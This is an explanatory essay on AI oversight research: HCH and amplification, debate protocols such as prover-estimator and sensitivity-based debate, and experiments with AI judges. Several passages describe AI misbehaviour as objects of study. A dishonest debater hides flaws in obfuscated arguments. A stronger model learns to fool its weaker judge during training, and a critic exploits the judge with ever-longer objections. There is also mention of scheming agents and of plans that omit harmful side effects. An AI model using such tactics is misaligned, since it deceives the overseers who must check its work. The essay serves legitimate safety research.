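A common objection to HCH concerns Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who wrote down nearly 3,900 results, almost all of them correct, and credited his family goddess with his insights. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and the house x for which the house numbers to its left and to its right have the same sum. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (an endless nested fraction) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

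A tree of people could easily find the house. The condition is x<sup>2</sup> = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 people could each take one value of n and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. The person with n = 288 would report that x is 204. People could also divide up the proof of Ramanujan's general answer once they had it, but it is harder to see who would come up with that answer. For the first four solutions, the fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) is 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. These are every second approximation in the continued fraction for √2, but someone would have to suspect a connection before anyone could ask about it.

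In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out any reasoning that works, or whether some of it is beyond human understanding. He calls a question-answering system universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation, so that it understands whatever the computation can be said to believe. A universal overseer would foresee any harm that an AI system foresaw from a plan it recommended. Christiano thinks the safety of amplification depends largely on whether HCH is universal. To be universal, HCH would have to understand why an AI system's guesses were good if the system reasoned as Ramanujan did.

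Christiano assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of N, it could also understand it with a budget of kN, where k is fairly small. Wei Dai doubted this. The people in the tree might have to untangle an opaque method and develop new theory to explain why it works, and the number of steps this takes could grow much faster than N. Suppose N is a million steps. If k is 10, understanding the computation takes ten million steps, but if the number grows with N<sup>2</sup>, it takes a trillion. One reply was that overseers could reject any computation they could not understand within the budget. That seems safe, but they would lose some of the insights that make a stronger system worth having.

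Rafael Harth argues in *Intuition* that Ramanujan was less unusual than he seems. People cannot observe how their brains work out where a ball will land, or how they know what 8 times 5 is. Harth calls such steps "primitives" and thinks that experts have more powerful ones. HCH divides a question among people, but it cannot divide a primitive, which happens inside one person's head. People usually need long experience to develop new primitives. If mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, that is 40,000 turns of 15 minutes, and each new person starts without the intuitions that earlier people were developing. A tree of experts would start with better primitives but could not add many. This is a serious problem for the hope that many short contributions can replace one person's unlimited time, because that person would develop new intuitions along the way.

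The best reply is that distillation may train the missing intuition into the next model. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with Christiano, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that repeated rounds should produce one model that imitates a whole HCH tree. The person in each new round could then do in one step what had taken a team many steps.

Amplification could work well for insights that a tree of subquestions can reach slowly, but it is less promising for insights the tree never reaches. The 2018 experiments tested it only on puzzles that the researchers already knew how to split.

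### Splitting as a scarce skill

In 2022 John Wentworth, who had repeated the harsh account of Ought's relay, argued that anyone who has worked at a company knows how badly people split problems. In his experience, a product designer who can also write code does much better than a designer working with an engineer. He expects a business owner who knows contract law to get a better contract than one who has to explain everything to a lawyer. Companies would gain a lot by closing these gaps but have not managed to.

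Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets split some problems well. But amplification has to split every sub-problem at every level, and one that nobody can split may make the whole task fail. If a task had 1,000 sub-problems, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being splittable, there would be a 37 per cent chance that all of them could be split.

Another participant in the discussion gave an example from designing electronic devices. A team of ten could design a better device than any one member could, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with overlapping knowledge. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. He thought 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely.

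A commenter objected that companies regularly achieve things that individuals cannot. He said that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's sale price rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth replied that success may lead to hiring rather than the other way round, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people have 100 times as many working hours as one. The question for amplification is whether a group can succeed when nobody does a large part of the work, and the growth of companies is weak evidence about that.

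Wei Dai made a better objection, that HCH removes the usual causes of inefficiency. Economists explain the failures of firms and markets by assuming that people want different things. Copies of one person have no reason to compete for credit, and HCH has unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal.

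Someone else described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that each person would pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The price helped because, even though everyone had been honest, it is hard to know how much somebody else wants to go for a walk. So people with shared interests still have to work to find out what others know. Wei Dai thought HCH could handle that work, which seems right when somebody knows what to ask. Free labour helps less when nobody suspects that a laser problem has anything to do with an algorithm.

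Before anyone played Ought's relay, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that one of its hard problems would take more than 50 times as long to solve by relay. He was nonetheless more hopeful about amplification, because its developers could work out a good way of coordinating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this but said that if the case for HCH rests on it, testing it on people should be a high priority.

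Shah also noted that after 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each, a model approximates an organisation of 2<sup>100</sup> members, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Neither has evidence about organisations of that size, so anyone who hopes the trend reverses needs a separate argument for why it would.

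### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Wentworth thinks a large tree would also spread persuasive errors, even if everyone in it meant well. Someone near the bottom might ignore the question and instead write a compelling argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The next person would pass it on because it sounds important.

In the tree of 11,111 people, three people stand between each person at the bottom and the person at the top. Suppose ten people at the bottom send such messages, and everyone who receives one has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on. About seven of the ten will reach the top. If people pass on ordinary remarks 10 per cent of the time, one in 1,000 will reach the top. The tree therefore selects for persuasive messages, and a larger tree has more of them to select from.

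A rule against such messages would risk losing discoveries, since several in Galaxy Zoo began when a volunteer reported something nobody had asked about. Someone with 15 minutes may be unable to tell such a report from a persuasive mistake. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments, since a test can expose an idea that merely sounds good. He also thought copies of himself might watch for the problem, but he suspected most people would say the same of themselves and be wrong.

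Recent evidence suggests that copies of one model may be especially vulnerable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of seven AI judges discuss claims about science and technology, after giving some judges a true background belief and others a false one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority with the true belief gave up the correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those in the minority with the false belief adopted it only 8.6 per cent of the time. With a mixture of models and personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so the discussion favoured the truth. The discussions were short and the models had been told what to believe, but the result may still matter for HCH, which consists entirely of copies.

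### Finding an answer and checking one

Checking an insight is often easier than having it. Mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's results by ordinary steps, although none seems to have shared his way of finding them.

Current models are also better at checking than at solving. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models on programming problems and on puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems and correctly judged whether an answer was right 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Approving every answer would have been correct about 60 to 74 per cent of the time, so the models' checking was better than blanket approval but still far from perfect.

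Some checks cannot be reduced to easy questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how far an experiment on one AI model bears on whether a newer agent is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong judgement could invalidate a whole safety assessment. Splitting such a check into parts still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

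Overseers also need to know what an AI system has left out. The system may give accurate reasons for a plan without mentioning the plan's harmful side effect. Debate is meant to solve this, because the opposing system can win by pointing out the side effect.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In a debate, one system makes a claim and supports it with smaller claims. Its opponent disputes one of these, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge might have to read. Suppose one debater writes out every step of a calculation, each resulting in a 0 or a 1, and the opponent points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the position of that step, its result and the two results it depends on, which comes to about 23 bits for a calculation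 of a million steps. However, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows where the error is.

Real debaters may not know where an argument goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

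They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Further splitting doesn't help. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains it. 999 of those claims are true, so even if a judge could check one range at random, they would find nothing wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. An HCH tree that split the question this way would also struggle, because nearly everyone would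 correctly report that their range contained no factor, and the person whose range did contain one would probably fail to find it.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They worried more about their physics debates. To defend a wrong answer in those, a debater repeatedly asserts related claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and that each have about a 50 per cent chance of being true anyway. After ten such claims, the chance that all are true is about one in 1,000, but even the debater need not know which are false.

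Honest arguments looked much the same. In two examples, the honest side had made about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and many of them could each have ruined the conclusion if wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. They considered this a limit on amplification as well as debate.

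An AI system may be unable to give a shorter argument when asked. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the system may have a short justification in its own terms, while the version a person can check is far too long to write out. Experts have a similar problem when they must justify to a beginner something they know from experience. The difficulty of splitting an insight into smaller steps therefore arises again when people try to check it.

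### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and must say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. The prover gains if it finds a real error in the estimates and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

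Suppose the prover divides the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into four ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor is not in it. The estimator can give each claim a 75 per cent chance of being true and add that one of the four must be false. The prover doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so it cannot gain by disputing any of these estimates.

The paper proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover can split the problem in a stable way into questions that it can answer. It also proves that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's expected gains low, on average over many questions, without needing vastly more computing power. But the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a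 billion.

Stability is the more important assumption. A split has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the main answer changes with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means the conclusion can survive some errors. For example, a few wrong tunnel prices don't matter if one design for a transport system costs half as much as another, but a single price may decide the comparison if the two cost almost the same.

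If a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones. Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had worried about true arguments that a judge cannot tell from false ones, and rejecting both does not help with those. The July 2026 version corrects an error that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found in the main theorem's definition of stability.

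The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice defends a claim by splitting it into sub-claims. Her opponent, Bob, can either object that the split is too sensitive to errors or choose a sub-claim to examine. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error if he picks a paper at random. If she says that only 50 do, being wrong about a single paper may be enough to change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in 50. He can then win by objecting that her split is too sensitive to errors.

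| Argument | ρ | Bob's chance of exposing a false claim after five such splits |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | About 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 1 in 310 million |
| All 99 steps must be correct | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

With the first kind of argument, a few thousand debates would almost certainly expose a false claim. With the last kind, debate is no better than searching the whole tree. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works on each individual question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

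Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks for human judgements and uses no information about how people reach them. Better rules alone will therefore not solve the problem of fragile arguments. Mathematical proofs are often fragile, since one false lemma can invalidate everything that follows. For those, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof that Lean can check and reserving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

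### Experiments on debate and critique

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether an opponent protects a judge from persuasive mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the weaker model judged alone, its approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the stronger model was learning to fool it. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers.

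The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting it to 150 words, and they think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach a system to exploit its judge. Such a limit could be a problem for questions that need a long explanation.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker judge check a stronger model's answer. In five pairings of model and judge, they compared debate with letting the stronger model argue for its answer unopposed. In three of them, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critics in those two pairings were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the criticism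 instead of checking it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing. The problems were small enough to deal with in one message, so the result is weak evidence about debates that have to follow a long argument through many rounds.

Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single AI adviser left it at about 50 per cent. The people who read debates had started about ten points lower, so debate looks better when measured by gains than by final scores. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 per cent accuracy, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 per cent.

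Barnes has argued that such experiments should test whether a method gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline. An accuracy of 65 per cent is far below that standard. The debates in all three studies were also short, so they did not test whether a dishonest debater could hide a flaw in a very long argument.

There is less evidence about splitting tasks and about chains of criticism. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) still calls the empirical support for debate and similar methods limited, though it mentions early success in 2021 with summarising books piece by piece. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people judge criticisms of answers, then criticisms of those criticisms, and so on. This helped people, perhaps because comparing two criticisms is easier than judging an answer from scratch.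 When AI models wrote and judged the criticisms, they tended to add up the earlier verdicts instead of looking for the decisive error.
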